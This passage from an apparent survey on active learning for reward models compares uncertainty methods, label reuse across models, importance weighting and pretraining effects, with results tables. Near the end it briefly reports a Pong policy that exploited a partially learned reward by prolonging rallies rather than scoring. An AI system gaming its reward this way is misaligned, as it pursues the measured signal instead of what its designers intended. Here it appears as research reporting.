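*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four of these methods: 20 small heads, eight LoRA members, dropout with 20 masks, and the Bayesian linear head without the factor p(1 − p). They were trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The base models were general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which were already reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion. LoRA and dropout were tested only up to 4 billion parameters because they took so much computation.

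For each response, the method's reward and uncertainty give an interval of plausible rewards. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap, and ranks the methods by

score = CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T)

Here T and F are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident predictions in each group. A method that makes 1,000 predictions, with 800 right (400 of them confident) and 200 wrong (40 of them confident), scores 0.48 − 0.11 = 0.37.

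The Bayesian linear head had the best score in most settings but fell behind the small heads on one of the three training datasets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method, especially for the two methods that use frozen embeddings. Both did worse than LoRA and dropout, which can adjust the model's internal features, when they started from a general language model, but they improved greatly when they started from a Skywork reward model. The Skywork models had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs, so the improvement reflects much more preference data as well as better-suited features. Scores rose more slowly as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in the larger ones.

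A method could score well in these rankings without any information about where data are missing. Suppose it assigned the same uncertainty to every response. Its intervals would still not overlap when the two rewards were far enough apart, and predictions with large reward gaps are usually right. *RewardUQ* also checks whether the methods' upper and lower bounds on the preference probability are calibrated, and finds mostly small errors. But this check penalises only bounds that are too narrow, so bounds of 0 and 1 on every comparison would pass it perfectly. The study did not use any of the methods to choose comparisons for labelling.

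### Calibration, ranking and usefulness

An uncertainty estimate can be good in three senses. It is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. It ranks errors well if it is higher where the model is more wrong. It is useful for selection if labelling the items it ranks highest improves the model more than labelling random ones.

Good calibration, a good ranking of errors and a useful choice of comparisons to review do not guarantee one another. A reward model that is right 62% of the time and gives its favoured response a probability of 0.62 on every comparison is perfectly calibrated, but its uncertainty never varies, so it cannot rank comparisons by their chance of error. Doubling every uncertainty ruins the calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged. Even a perfect ranking of errors would still put unlearnable comparisons and near-duplicates at the top.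 Osband and colleagues prove that a model can predict single labels almost as well as possible and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, because single predictions do not distinguish an ambiguous item from an unfamiliar one.

In *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict properties of materials, including formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. They left all compounds containing either fluorine or iron out of the training data, then selected from the omitted compounds by uncertainty. The networks extended well to iron, with an average error 1.7 times that on familiar compounds. For fluorine the error was 30 times that on familiar compounds, and the error bars from an ensemble of five networks were far too small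 to cover it.

Dale and colleagues recalibrated the uncertainties on familiar compounds, using either rescaling or a neural network. The corrections carried over unevenly to unfamiliar compounds and generally did not improve selection. Rescaling could hardly have improved it, since it does not change which compounds rank highest. On fluorine, random selection matched or beat every uncertainty-based method until a fifth of the available fluorine compounds had been added to the training data. On iron, the ensemble consistently beat random selection, but by less than the variation between five runs.

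This experiment also bears on Gleave and Irving's explanation. The five networks started from different weights and did not share a pretrained language model. Random forests (collections of decision trees) showed a similar pattern. Sharing a pretrained model can make an ensemble worse, but members that share only their training data may also make the same mistakes on unfamiliar items. A reward model receives such items whenever the policy starts to produce a new kind of response.

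The score used to select comparisons matters as well as the method used to estimate uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trained small reward models on 12 simulated control tasks with a budget of 60 comparisons and 12 random seeds. They compared an ensemble, dropout, two Bayesian approximations and their own method, which tracks uncertainty in 200 numbers that adjust all the network's weights. With information gain as the score, which is the same quantity as BALD, all five methods did at least as well as random selection. The same was not true with entropy or with disagreement between members. Their own method had the lowest calibration error on the one task where they measured it, but the ensemble did better on the Brier score, which also rewards predictions that separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones.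 They say it is unclear whether their method would work for reward models the size of large language models.

Disagreement here means the variance of the ensemble members' predictions, the same rule that failed for Gleave and Irving. This rule can rank comparisons quite differently from BALD, as two invented pairs show.

| Members' predictions | Variance | BALD (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| half 0.45, half 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.007 |
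| half 0.93, half 0.99 | 0.0009 | 0.019 |

Variance ranks the first pair higher, although its label will be close to a coin toss whichever half of the members is right. BALD ranks the second higher, because an unexpected label there would be much stronger evidence against the members that predicted 0.99. When labels are as noisy as those on the Reddit summaries, a large share of the pairs selected by variance could be like the first. Gleave and Irving did not try BALD. They thought the selection rule was unlikely to be the whole problem, since Christiano and colleagues had some success with variance on robots and games.

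Melo and colleagues found that BALD alone did no better than random selection on the same comparisons. But their bonus for varied prompts worked better with BALD than without it, so their ensemble's disagreement must have carried some information about what the model had left to learn.

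## Labels chosen with one model and used to train another

Developers usually keep their labels when they replace the model that helped to choose them. The sixth premise is that labels chosen to suit the old model also suit the new one. Lowell and colleagues call these the acquisition model and the successor model. The worry that the labels may not suit the new model goes back at least to Settles, whom Margatina and Aletras quote as saying that a training set built with an active learner is "inherently tied" to the model that generated it. They also cite Baldridge and Osborne's 2004 paper on the total cost of annotation in connection with this problem. A method that reduces the number of labels the first model needs may still be a net loss if every later model learns less from those labels.

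### What a selected set leaves out

A set chosen by uncertainty consists mostly of items the selecting model was uncertain about, and which items those are depends on that model's features and mistakes. The set contains few examples of what the selecting model had already learned, and a successor trained on the set may not have learned the same things.

Suppose reviewers prefer accurate, short responses, and the selecting model has learned the preference for brevity from its seed set but cannot judge accuracy. Its predictions are confident when two responses differ a lot in length, so it selects pairs of nearly equal length, where the difference might be a tenth of that in a random pair. Information about the length preference grows with the square of the difference, so each selected label gives a successor about a hundredth as much of it as a random label would, assuming reviewers find the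 two choices equally close. The successor can still train on the seed set, but if its features differ from the selecting model's, it may need more examples than the seed set contains to learn the same preference.

The same labels could also be unusually good for training a successor model. If the successor can judge accuracy, pairs of equal length are ideal for learning how much accuracy matters, because length can't obscure the effect. The mechanism explains why changing models could matter, but experiments are needed to determine whether it usually hurts.

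### Between different kinds of classifier

In their text-classification tests, Lowell and colleagues also trained each model on the items that the other models had selected. The table shows the LSTM's accuracy when entropy was the selection score and 20% of the pool was labelled.

| Dataset | Random labels | Chosen by SVM | Chosen by CNN | Chosen by LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 67.2% | 65.1% | 65.8% | 67.0% |
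| Subjective and objective statements | 86.7% | 86.3% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| TREC questions | 71.5% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 73.3% |
| Customer reviews | 68.0% | 66.6% | 66.5% | 66.3% |

On the film reviews, the LSTM gained nothing from its own selections and lost another one to two points when a different model selected the examples. On the statements, the same change turned a gain of 0.9 points into a loss. Across all models, datasets, scores and training-set sizes, labels chosen by a different model beat random labels in 48 of 128 comparisons (37.5%), compared with 60.9% when the same model selected and learned.

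However, the largest loss in these tests came from labels that none of the three models could learn much from, rather than from the change of model. On the customer reviews, a committee of LSTMs chose labels that reduced the CNN's accuracy from 74.1% to 65.2%. With those labels, all three models, including the LSTM, scored between 65% and 66%, only slightly above the 64% or so that always giving the more common answer would score.

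Comparing each model's own selections with those of the other models gives a better estimate of the effect of switching models. With entropy, labels chosen by the model being trained averaged about 0.3 points above random selection, and labels chosen by a different model averaged about 0.3 points below it. The drop was modest, and in 9 of 24 cases a model did best with labels that another model had chosen.

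Lowell and colleagues checked whether training on another model's selections changed how the neural networks represented text. They ranked the test items by their similarity to one another in a network trained on its own selections and in one trained on another model's. The rankings correlated above 0.95, so the networks had learned much the same representations, and something else must explain the differences in accuracy.

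Named-entity recognition was an exception here too. Labels chosen with the other model beat labels chosen at random in 15 of 16 comparisons and tied in the last, with gains of up to 1.6 F1 points. Sentences that contain many names are probably useful to almost any model, but items that are useful only because they lie near one model's boundary may not help another.

Munjal and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images selected with VGG16 to train two other image networks. Selection had given VGG16 itself no advantage over random choice, so there was no advantage to lose by changing networks. Wide-ResNet scored 1.0 point lower with 10,000 images chosen by a committee of VGG16 networks than with the same number chosen at random, but 0.5 points higher with 15,000. When trained with regularisation, ResNet-18 scored within 0.6 points of its random-selection result with every selected set.

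### Between pretrained language models

Similar pretraining might be expected to make models uncertain about the same items. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues tested this in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) with three pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used each model to select 1,500 texts from each of four datasets, 50 at a time, by entropy, core-set selection or BADGE, and then trained the other two models on those texts. They ran each of the 72 resulting combinations with 20 different seed sets and compared average F1 over the whole labelling process with that of the same model trained on randomly chosen texts.

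Labels chosen with one model and used to train another were significantly better than random labels in 40 of the 72 combinations and significantly worse in 17. When the same model chose the labels and trained on them, they were significantly better in 25 of 36 combinations and significantly worse in 2. Changing the model therefore raised the share of significantly worse results from about 6% to 24%. The table shows that these results depended heavily on the selection method and that most came early.

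| Method | Worse than random | No clear difference | Better than random | Worse, ignoring the first 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 11 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Core-set | 4 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| BADGE | 2 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| All | 17 | 15 | 40 | 5 |

All 18 transfers on the subjective and objective statements, the easiest task, succeeded, while 15 of the 17 failures were on TREC and a collection of news articles. Transfers failed most often when ELECTRA was the successor, with 9 failures in 24, compared with 4 each for BERT and RoBERTa.

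To explain the pattern, Jelenić and colleagues measured how differently two models select texts. For each round, they paired every text chosen by one model with a text chosen by the other, making the pairs as similar as possible. They measured the distance between paired texts using fixed word vectors from neither model, then averaged over the pairs and the rounds. They call the result acquisition sequence mismatch. Transfer tended to work better when the mismatch was low, but the correlations were weak, from −0.11 on the statements to −0.38 on TREC. The strongest correlation accounts for about 14% of the variation in the rankings.

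A developer could rarely use this measure to predict a particular transfer, because it requires running the whole selection process with both models, including labeling the second model's choices, and the second model may not exist yet. The more practical finding is that the selection method affected the mismatch more than the pair of models did. BADGE had the lowest mismatch. Core-set selection had the highest, probably because it depends on distances inside one model's representation.

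Two models using entropy selected different texts in each round, yet after 1,500 labels their complete sets were more alike than those produced with any other method. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that selecting by entropy covers the boundary between classes one region at a time, and that different models start with different regions. BADGE spreads each batch along the whole boundary. If they are right, a small set chosen by entropy is the riskiest kind to use for training a successor model.

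According to Jelenić and colleagues, Tomanek and Morik (2011) tested label reuse among simpler text classifiers and found that it worked in most cases, but that neither the similarity of the models nor the similarity of the samples explained when it worked. Lowell and colleagues cite the same study as consistent with their own good results on named-entity recognition.

### Correcting the bias with weights

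Training minimises the model's average penalty on the labelled items, as a stand-in for its average penalty on the whole pool. When items are selected at random, the labelled average is a fair estimate of the pool average for any fixed model. Selecting by uncertainty usually makes the estimate too high, because it collects hard items. Statisticians have a standard correction for samples that over-represent some items.

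For example, suppose 80% of a pool is easy, with a penalty of 0.1 per item, and 20% is hard, with a penalty of 1.0. The average penalty over the pool is 0.28. If half the labelled items are hard, the average over the labelled set is 0.55. Importance weights multiply each penalty by the item type's share of the pool divided by its share of the labelled set. This ratio is 1.6 for easy items and 0.4 for hard ones, so the weighted average is 0.28 again.

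Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, adapted this idea to active learning, where each choice depends on the earlier ones and no item gets a second label. If reviewers label M of the N items in a pool, the weight on the mth label is

weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

where q is the probability with which the method chose that item at that step. Under random selection, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. With 100 labels from a pool of 1,000, the first item gets a weight of about 0.28 if it was five times as likely to be chosen as under random selection, and about 4.6 if it was a fifth as likely.

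The correction works fully only if every item had some chance of selection. A method that always takes the highest-scoring items gives the others no chance, and reweighting the labelled items cannot show how the model does on the ones left out. Farquhar and colleagues therefore draw items at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores. The weights don't depend on which model is trained afterwards, so the developer could also use them to train a successor, but only if it recorded the probabilities when choosing the items.

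Weights matter most for a model that is too simple to fit everything. A straight line can't fit curved data everywhere, so it fits best where the labels are concentrated. In a toy linear-regression problem, the weights brought the test error close to the best possible with only a few labels. A flexible network can fit each region more or less separately, so the weights matter less. When Farquhar and colleagues used the weights to train a neural network on an unbalanced set of handwritten digits with noisy labels, its accuracy fell slightly.

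They attribute this to two errors that had partly cancelled out. An overfitted network does better on its training labels than on new data, so the average penalty on those labels is too low. Selecting hard items raises that average, which is why the selection bias can act as a mild form of regularisation. Removing that bias leaves the error from overfitting uncorrected.

Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) doubt this account in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*. They used a type of network that overfits less and repeated each experiment 40 times on regression datasets. The weights should have been useful with this network, but they made almost no difference. They propose that weighting removes bias but adds variance, because a few heavily weighted labels have too much influence. In the example of easy and hard items, if all the labels are equally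 noisy, a standard formula for effective sample size implies that 100 weighted labels are worth only about 74 unweighted ones.

By analogy, a linear reward head on fixed features should benefit more from the weights than a reward model whose parameters are all trained. Neither paper tested reward models or a change of model. The weights are safer to use in evaluation, where Farquhar and colleagues recommend them because overfitting is no longer an issue. A new reward model tested on comparisons that were difficult for its predecessor will probably look worse than it would on the whole pool.

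### Reward models and the comparisons they inherit

Developers often retrain a reward model on a new base model and keep the old comparisons, but the new base model can change which comparisons are hard. The benchmark paper *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour responses written by their own base model or its relatives, and that differences in training data do not explain this. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons may therefore make different mistakes.

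A direct test would use one language reward model to choose comparisons, train both that model and a different successor on them, and compare each with a copy of it trained on randomly chosen comparisons. No such test seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Zhao and Jun, for instance, chose comparisons with the same reward head that they trained on them.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Thirty language models answered each of about 60,000 prompts, and a selection rule picked two of the answers for another language model to judge. The rules based on predicted rewards used an ensemble of small heads on a frozen language model. All the results are for a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers trained on the comparisons. The table shows how much this model improved on its *RewardBench 2* score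 of 0.290 before training.

| Rule | Pair it selects | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Random | any two answers | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | the pair with the most uncertain preference | +0.297 |
| DTS | two answers that may be the best | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | a cautious choice of best answer and its closest rival | +0.230 |
| DRTS | one answer that may be the best and one that may be the worst | +0.312 |
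| DeltaUCB | the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise, so InfoMax, the rule based purely on uncertainty, tied with random selection. DeltaUCB clearly beat random selection, which shows that comparisons chosen with one reward model can be useful for training another. The two rules designed to find the best answers did worse than random selection, probably because they tended to pair two strong answers.

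These results don't show how much changing models hurt performance, because the researchers did not compare the rules on the ensemble that made the selections. The design was also a mild test of selection bias, because every rule chose one pair for every prompt. None could leave out a whole topic, as a method that chooses among prompts might. The ranking of the rules changed when the researchers trained a policy directly on the same comparisons.

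Some information about which comparisons are useful does carry over to larger reward models. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learn how much weight to give each comparison in a set that is already labelled. They adjust the weights until a reward model trained with them does well on a small, carefully labelled target set. Weights learned with a model of 0.5 billion parameters also improved models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The method doesn't reduce the original labelling, but it might help a developer reuse the labels. In one experiment with scientific, mathematical and coding comparisons, using 250 of them to set the weights and the rest for training worked better at every budget than training on all of them.

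The same study shows how selection can bias a reward model. Some of its baseline methods keep only the labelled comparisons that seem most helpful for the target set. When they kept a small share, the preferred responses in it tended to be longer. Driss and colleagues suggest that the reward model then learned to use length as a shortcut, which would explain why its test loss rose sharply. These methods do not select by uncertainty, but a later model trained on the comparisons they kept would inherit the same skew toward longer responses.

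Both the reward model and the outputs change. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiment, for example, list-style answers became more common. Comparisons chosen because the reward model was unsure about the old outputs may provide little information about the new ones.

Developers commonly limit this problem in two ways. One is to penalise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and a reference model, which discourages the policy from drifting too far, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The other is to keep collecting comparisons sampled from the policy's recent behaviour, as in the loop that *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes.

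Drift also makes labels on randomly chosen outputs out of date, so drift alone is not a reason to prefer random selection. A random sample contains the old outputs in their original proportions, while a selected one may have more of the unusual responses that later become common. Nobody seems to have measured which kind of sample becomes less useful sooner. Importance weights would not correct for drift, because they restore the proportions of the old pool, which the policy's outputs no longer match.

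## What large pretrained models change

The seventh premise is that random selection leaves room for improvement. Pretraining could plausibly make this more or less true, and experiments support both arguments. A model pretrained on much of the internet has already learned most of what models once needed labels to learn, such as which words express anger or what a bird looks like. It then needs labels only to specify the developer's task, and almost any few hundred would be enough. *Random Is Hard to Beat* gives this as one reason why selection was redundant in its experiments. But a model with good features can also separate unfamiliar items from familiar ones, so its uncertainty may finally indicate what the labels have left out.

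### Misleading backgrounds and rare products

*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that pretraining helps selection. It uses tasks in which typical examples leave it unclear what the developer wants. In one task, Waterbirds, a classifier must tell land birds from water birds in images where the birds have been pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training pool, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, so a classifier that used only the background would be right 95% of the time there, but only half the time on the test data. Only the 5% of training images in which bird and background disagree show that the label depends on the bird.

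Treeperson works the same way with unedited photographs. The task is to detect people. In the pool of images, people mostly appear with buildings, and images without people mostly contain trees. In the other two tasks, the useful examples are rare and no feature is deliberately misleading. The iWildCam task is to identify the species in wildlife-camera photographs, most of which contain no animals, and the Amazon task is to predict the star rating of a product review.

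Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned image models pretrained on ImageNet and, for the reviews, RoBERTa-Large. On Waterbirds they started with 40 labels and added 320, five at a time, always choosing the images the model was least confident about. The last column below shows the number of labels random selection needed to reach its final accuracy, divided by the number uncertainty selection needed to reach that same accuracy.

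| Task | Scarce examples in the pool | Gain over random selection | Labels needed by random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | birds on the wrong background | 11 points | 5 times as many |
| iWildCam | most animal species | 9 points | 1.8 times as many |
| Treeperson | people near trees, buildings without people | 2 points | 1.6 times as many |
| Amazon | low ratings, unusual products | 1 point | 1.3 times as many |

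Without pretraining, the same image networks did no better with uncertainty-based selection than with random selection, and sometimes did worse. On Waterbirds, a network without pretraining picked too many images with water in the background, regardless of the bird, while the pretrained networks picked both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The amount of pretraining data also mattered. On iWildCam, two models pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet beat random selection, but a model pretrained on the smaller version did not.

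The Waterbirds result depends a lot on the test data, where mismatched images are ten times as common as in the pool. Selection raised accuracy on those images by about 25 points, but this would add only about 1.25 points to the average if they made up 5% of the test data, as they do in the pool. Which figure matters more depends on the errors the developer is worried about. A policy trained against a reward model will drift towards whatever the reward model overrates, so the reward model's performance on rare cases may matter more than their current share suggests.

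Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes the relevant features easy to separate with a simple boundary. To test this, they trained linear classifiers to identify which of the four combinations of bird and background an image showed. The classifiers were right 40% of the time with pretrained features, compared with 31% with features from an untrained network and 25% for guessing. This difference supports the explanation but seems too small to account for a fivefold saving by itself. The explanation better fits the results on tissue samples with tumours and on satellite photographs, both very unlike ImageNet. On these images, selecting by uncertainty did no better than selecting at random, or did worse, even with a pretrained model.

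Later in 2022, *Plex* reported smaller savings on standard image tasks. With pretrained models, margin sampling matched random selection's best accuracy using roughly 20% to 30% fewer labels, and the saving was greater with the larger pretraining set.

### Rare classes and unfinished training

In text classification, the early evidence for selection with pretrained models also came from unbalanced data. *Active Learning for BERT* (Ein-Dor, Halfon and colleagues, 2020) tested BERT on two-class tasks with small labeling budgets. Selection helped most when the starting labels came from a keyword search for the rarer class, which is probably how a developer would find the first examples of that class. *Multilingual Detection of Personal Employment Status on Twitter* (2022) notes that the rarer class still made up 10% to 15% of the examples available for selection in those tests, and that no single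 selection method stood out.

Whether selection appears to work can depend on how a developer fine-tunes the model. Jukić and Šnajder (2022), in *Smooth Sailing*, compared five selection methods with random selection on five text tasks, training the model the same way in each comparison. After five passes of fine-tuning on the labelled data, the methods did no better than random selection. When they first continued pretraining on the pool's unlabelled text and then fine-tuned for 15 passes, all five methods consistently beat random selection. Their rule for stopping training without a validation set also gave the methods an advantage.

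A likely reason is that a few passes barely train the new classification layer. With 100 labels in batches of 20, three passes amount to 15 updates, after which the model's uncertainty may reflect unfinished training more than missing data. *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022) reports that, on one Twitter task, BERT trained on 500 actively selected labels scored 0.568 higher in F1 after 20 passes than after three. A developer who used only three passes could easily have blamed the selection method. Ghose and Nguyen's good results with a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa are consistent with this explanation.

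### Recent tests with little to gain

Experiments from 2026 mostly support the view that a random sample is enough, though for different reasons. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. A language model had already removed comments that were not about immigration. They started with 30 labelled comments from the remainder and added 500 more, chosen by entropy, BALD, core-set selection, BADGE or at random. They used four pretrained models and ten random seeds.

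No method reliably beat random selection. Selecting by entropy came closest, scoring 0.2 to 2.6 F1 points higher with human labels, depending on the model. With labels from GPT-5.2, it scored between 2.6 points lower and 1.9 points higher. There was little room for improvement, since training on all 3,800 human labels beat training on 530 randomly chosen ones by only 2.3 to 4.9 points. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that random selection did well because filtering had left a pool full of relevant comments.

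They also had GPT-5.2 label the whole filtered pool of about 26,000 comments, an option that earlier developers did not have. This cost $28, plus $6 for the filtering, while the 530 human labels cost $44. With three of the four models, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels scored about 5 to 7 points higher than those trained on human labels chosen by entropy. However, between 11% and 30% of their errors came with a confidence above 0.9, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on all the human labels, so a review queue sorted by uncertainty would miss more of them.

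Instruction tuning, which trains a language model on example requests and good responses, gives similar results at a larger scale. In *Hidden Cartographer*, Qin, Qin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for three specialist fields. Experts could answer only 20% to 30% of the requests in each pool, and the final training set was half that size. The table shows average accuracy.

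| Training data | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 32.5% | 36.8% |
| Random selection | 48.6% | 35.4% | 74.6% |
| Core-set selection | 48.4% | 31.6% | 61.8% |
| BADGE | 47.4% | 34.1% | 72.7% |
| AIT, a method designed for instruction tuning | 37.5% | 37.7% | 60.3% |
| Hidden Cartographer | 51.5% | 44.7% | 77.9% |
| Whole pool | 53.1% | 34.2% | 58.6% |

In medicine, a random 15% of the pool achieved about three-quarters of the improvement from using the whole pool. The older selection methods beat random selection in only one of nine comparisons. Hidden Cartographer won in all three fields. It uses the model's internal state on a request to predict where the example would fall on a Dataset Map, then favours examples that are learnable but not trivial for the model, rather than uncertain ones.

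Most of the method's gain also came from selecting training examples after the labelling was done. When experts labelled a random 30% of the medical pool and the method only chose which half to train on, accuracy was already 51.0%. Using the method to choose what to label as well added half a percentage point. In law and finance, training on the whole pool gave worse results than training on a random fraction of it, so those scores depend on more than how much of the subject the training set covers.

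*Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026) found that selection was most useful with 150 labels and that its advantage shrank as the budget grew. In one of its settings, random selection needed 1,600 examples to reach 90% of the performance achieved with the full dataset, fewer than any other method. The paper attributes this to the uniform structure of summarisation benchmarks, so a moderately large random sample represents them well.

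### The cost of scoring a pool

Large models also increase the computation needed to score the pool for uncertainty, a step that random selection skips. A training step takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model once on the same text. If the pool is 100 times the size of the labelled set, scoring it once therefore takes about as much computation as 33 training passes through the labelled set, and scoring it in each of ten rounds takes about as much as 333.

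*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) cites earlier findings that common selection methods do worse than random selection once the computation used for selection is counted. It tested methods on pools of up to 5.8 million examples that already had responses. One method beat random selection by an average of two points while using less computation. Such a method can reduce the computation needed for training, but it doesn't reduce labelling, because the responses already exist.

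Scoring only part of the pool reduces the extra computation. In every round on the Amazon reviews, Tamkin and colleagues scored a fresh random subset of 2,000 reviews. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of active learning with language models, describes ActivePrune, which discards much of the pool before the main scoring. The extra computation may also be small compared with the reviewers' time. In a small Waterbirds test with 64 added labels, a run took 74 minutes with uncertainty sampling and 38 with random selection. At five minutes per label, the labelling alone would have taken more than five hours.

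Few practitioners seem to have used very large models to choose examples for labelling. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 144 people who work on language processing, carried out between December 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 63 had used active learning, and 33 described a project since 2020 in which people did the labelling. Uncertainty sampling was the most common method, usually with a small model such as BERT. Only two projects used a model with a billion parameters or more.

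The users called 91% of the projects successful and said active learning had been effective in 67%, and 28 of the 33 would use it again. But these figures reflect impressions rather than measured comparisons with random selection. The survey team had also emailed about 600 people who had published papers on active learning, and they may view it more favourably than most.

Among respondents who had never used active learning, 49% said they lacked the expertise, 37% expected setup to take too much work and 32% knew of no suitable tool. Fewer worried about biased samples (18%), doubted that it worked (14%) or found its benefit too hard to estimate in advance (12%). More than half would accept a one-day delay between batches, so waiting was less of an obstacle than Gonsior and colleagues assumed when they set their coffee-break limit.

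### When the missing lesson is rare

The two sets of results are compatible if selection beats random choice only when the examples the model still needs to learn from are rare in the pool and can be distinguished using the model's features. Suppose a reward model already judges clarity and politeness well, but has not learned that reviewers want a response to ask for the patient's age before recommending a dose. If 1% of the comparisons show this preference, a random sample of 500 will contain about 5 of them on average, and about one in eight such samples will contain fewer than three.

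Let p be the share of such comparisons in the pool, q their share among the selected comparisons, and k the number of them the model needs. Random sampling then takes about k/p labels and the selection method about k/q, so the selection method reduces the labels needed by a factor of q/p. The table uses k = 50.

| Situation | p | q | Random labels | Selected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, and the model is uncertain about them | 1% | 20% | 5,000 | 250 |
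| Rare, but they look like everything else | 1% | 1% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Rare, and the model is confidently wrong | 1% | 0.2% | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Common | 30% | 60% | 167 | 83 |

Since q cannot exceed 100%, no method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than a factor of 1/p. If 30% of the pool carries a lesson, that limit is about 3.3, and even perfect selection would save only 117 labels. This fits another test by Tamkin and colleagues, in which the advantage of selection on Waterbirds shrank steadily as they made mismatched images more common. It also fits the results from the filtered TikTok pool, where hostile comments were fairly common.

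Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested two tasks in which targets made up about 1% of the pool: finding world news among other articles, and finding hate speech aimed at religious groups. They fine-tuned a small version of RoBERTa on 100 starting labels, half of them targets, and then on 1,000 more, with 25 runs per method. In a second version, the starting labels left out part of the target. For the news task, they added sports articles to the target but left them out of the starting labels. For the hate speech task, the only hate speech in the starting labels was against Muslims.

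| | News: random | News: least confidence | Hate speech: random | Hate speech: least confidence | Hate speech: discriminative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, representative start | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| F1, partial start | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Share of the omitted part found | 56% | 90% | 17% | 2% | 55% |

The target classes were about equally rare in both tasks, yet uncertainty sampling clearly won on news and lost on hate speech. Silcock and Löwe suggest that the news classifier separated sports articles from the rest well enough to learn from the first few, while the hate-speech classifier never located its target well. The best method on hate speech was discriminative active learning, which ignores the predicted probabilities. That method usually lost to random selection in Ghose and Nguyen's tests, where the classes were not chosen for rarity.

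The formula above is too simple to explain the hate-speech result. With the partial start, least confidence found 69 new examples of religious hate speech in its 1,000 labels, compared with about 12 expected from a random sample. About 27 of the 69 came from the omitted groups, compared with an expected 8 at random. Measured by q/p, selection succeeded, but the classifier trained on those labels recognised less of the target than one trained on random labels. Most of the other 931 labels probably went to comments that resembled hate speech but were not, and a model whose features cannot separate the two may learn from those labels to reject both. Visibility therefore requires both that the target attract the model's uncertainty and that the model's features let it use the labels it gets.

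A developer who can name the missing lesson does not need uncertainty to find it, since searching for comparisons that mention doses would raise q directly. Searches can also miss relevant examples. Silcock and Löwe give the example of news about contraception, where the seemingly precise term "birth control" mostly finds articles with a Catholic perspective. Uncertainty is more attractive when nobody knows what is missing, but then nobody can estimate p or q beforehand.

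## Tests on preference data and reward models

Gleave and Irving selected comparisons from a fixed pool and found no gain over random selection, while BAL-PM and the D-optimal rule of Shen and colleagues did beat it. Several other tests generate multiple responses to each prompt and select only which two a reviewer should compare. Every prompt then gets the same share of the labeling budget, so no method can use too much of it on unlearnable prompts or repeated questions. The results still conflict. Some researchers report matching ordinary training with a tenth of the labels, while others find that random pairs produce a better policy than selected ones.

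### Robots, games and mazes

Christiano and colleagues ran an early test on simulated robots and Atari games. Their system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, used three reward models to predict the preferred clip in each pair, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. For the test, they chose pairs at random instead and changed nothing else. A program labeled 700 pairs for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, always preferring the clip with the higher true reward. They measured the true reward the trained policy earned, averaged over five runs on the robot tasks and three on the games.

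Selecting by variance had mixed results and made the policy worse on some tasks, perhaps partly because variance estimates from an ensemble of three are very noisy.

The timing of the labels mattered a great deal. When the system collected every label at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and the policy exploited the difference between the two. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies became extremely long. A comparison of two short clips also taught the reward model much more than a comparison of two single frames. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated control tasks. Selecting the pairs with the highest entropy from a pool ten times as large gave a modest gain over random selection, but the amount of behaviour each comparison covered mattered significantly more.

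Christiano and colleagues also could have saved little money by collecting fewer labels. They estimated the cost for an Atari game at about $36 for 5,000 labels, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 for computing. Halving the number of labels would have saved about $18.

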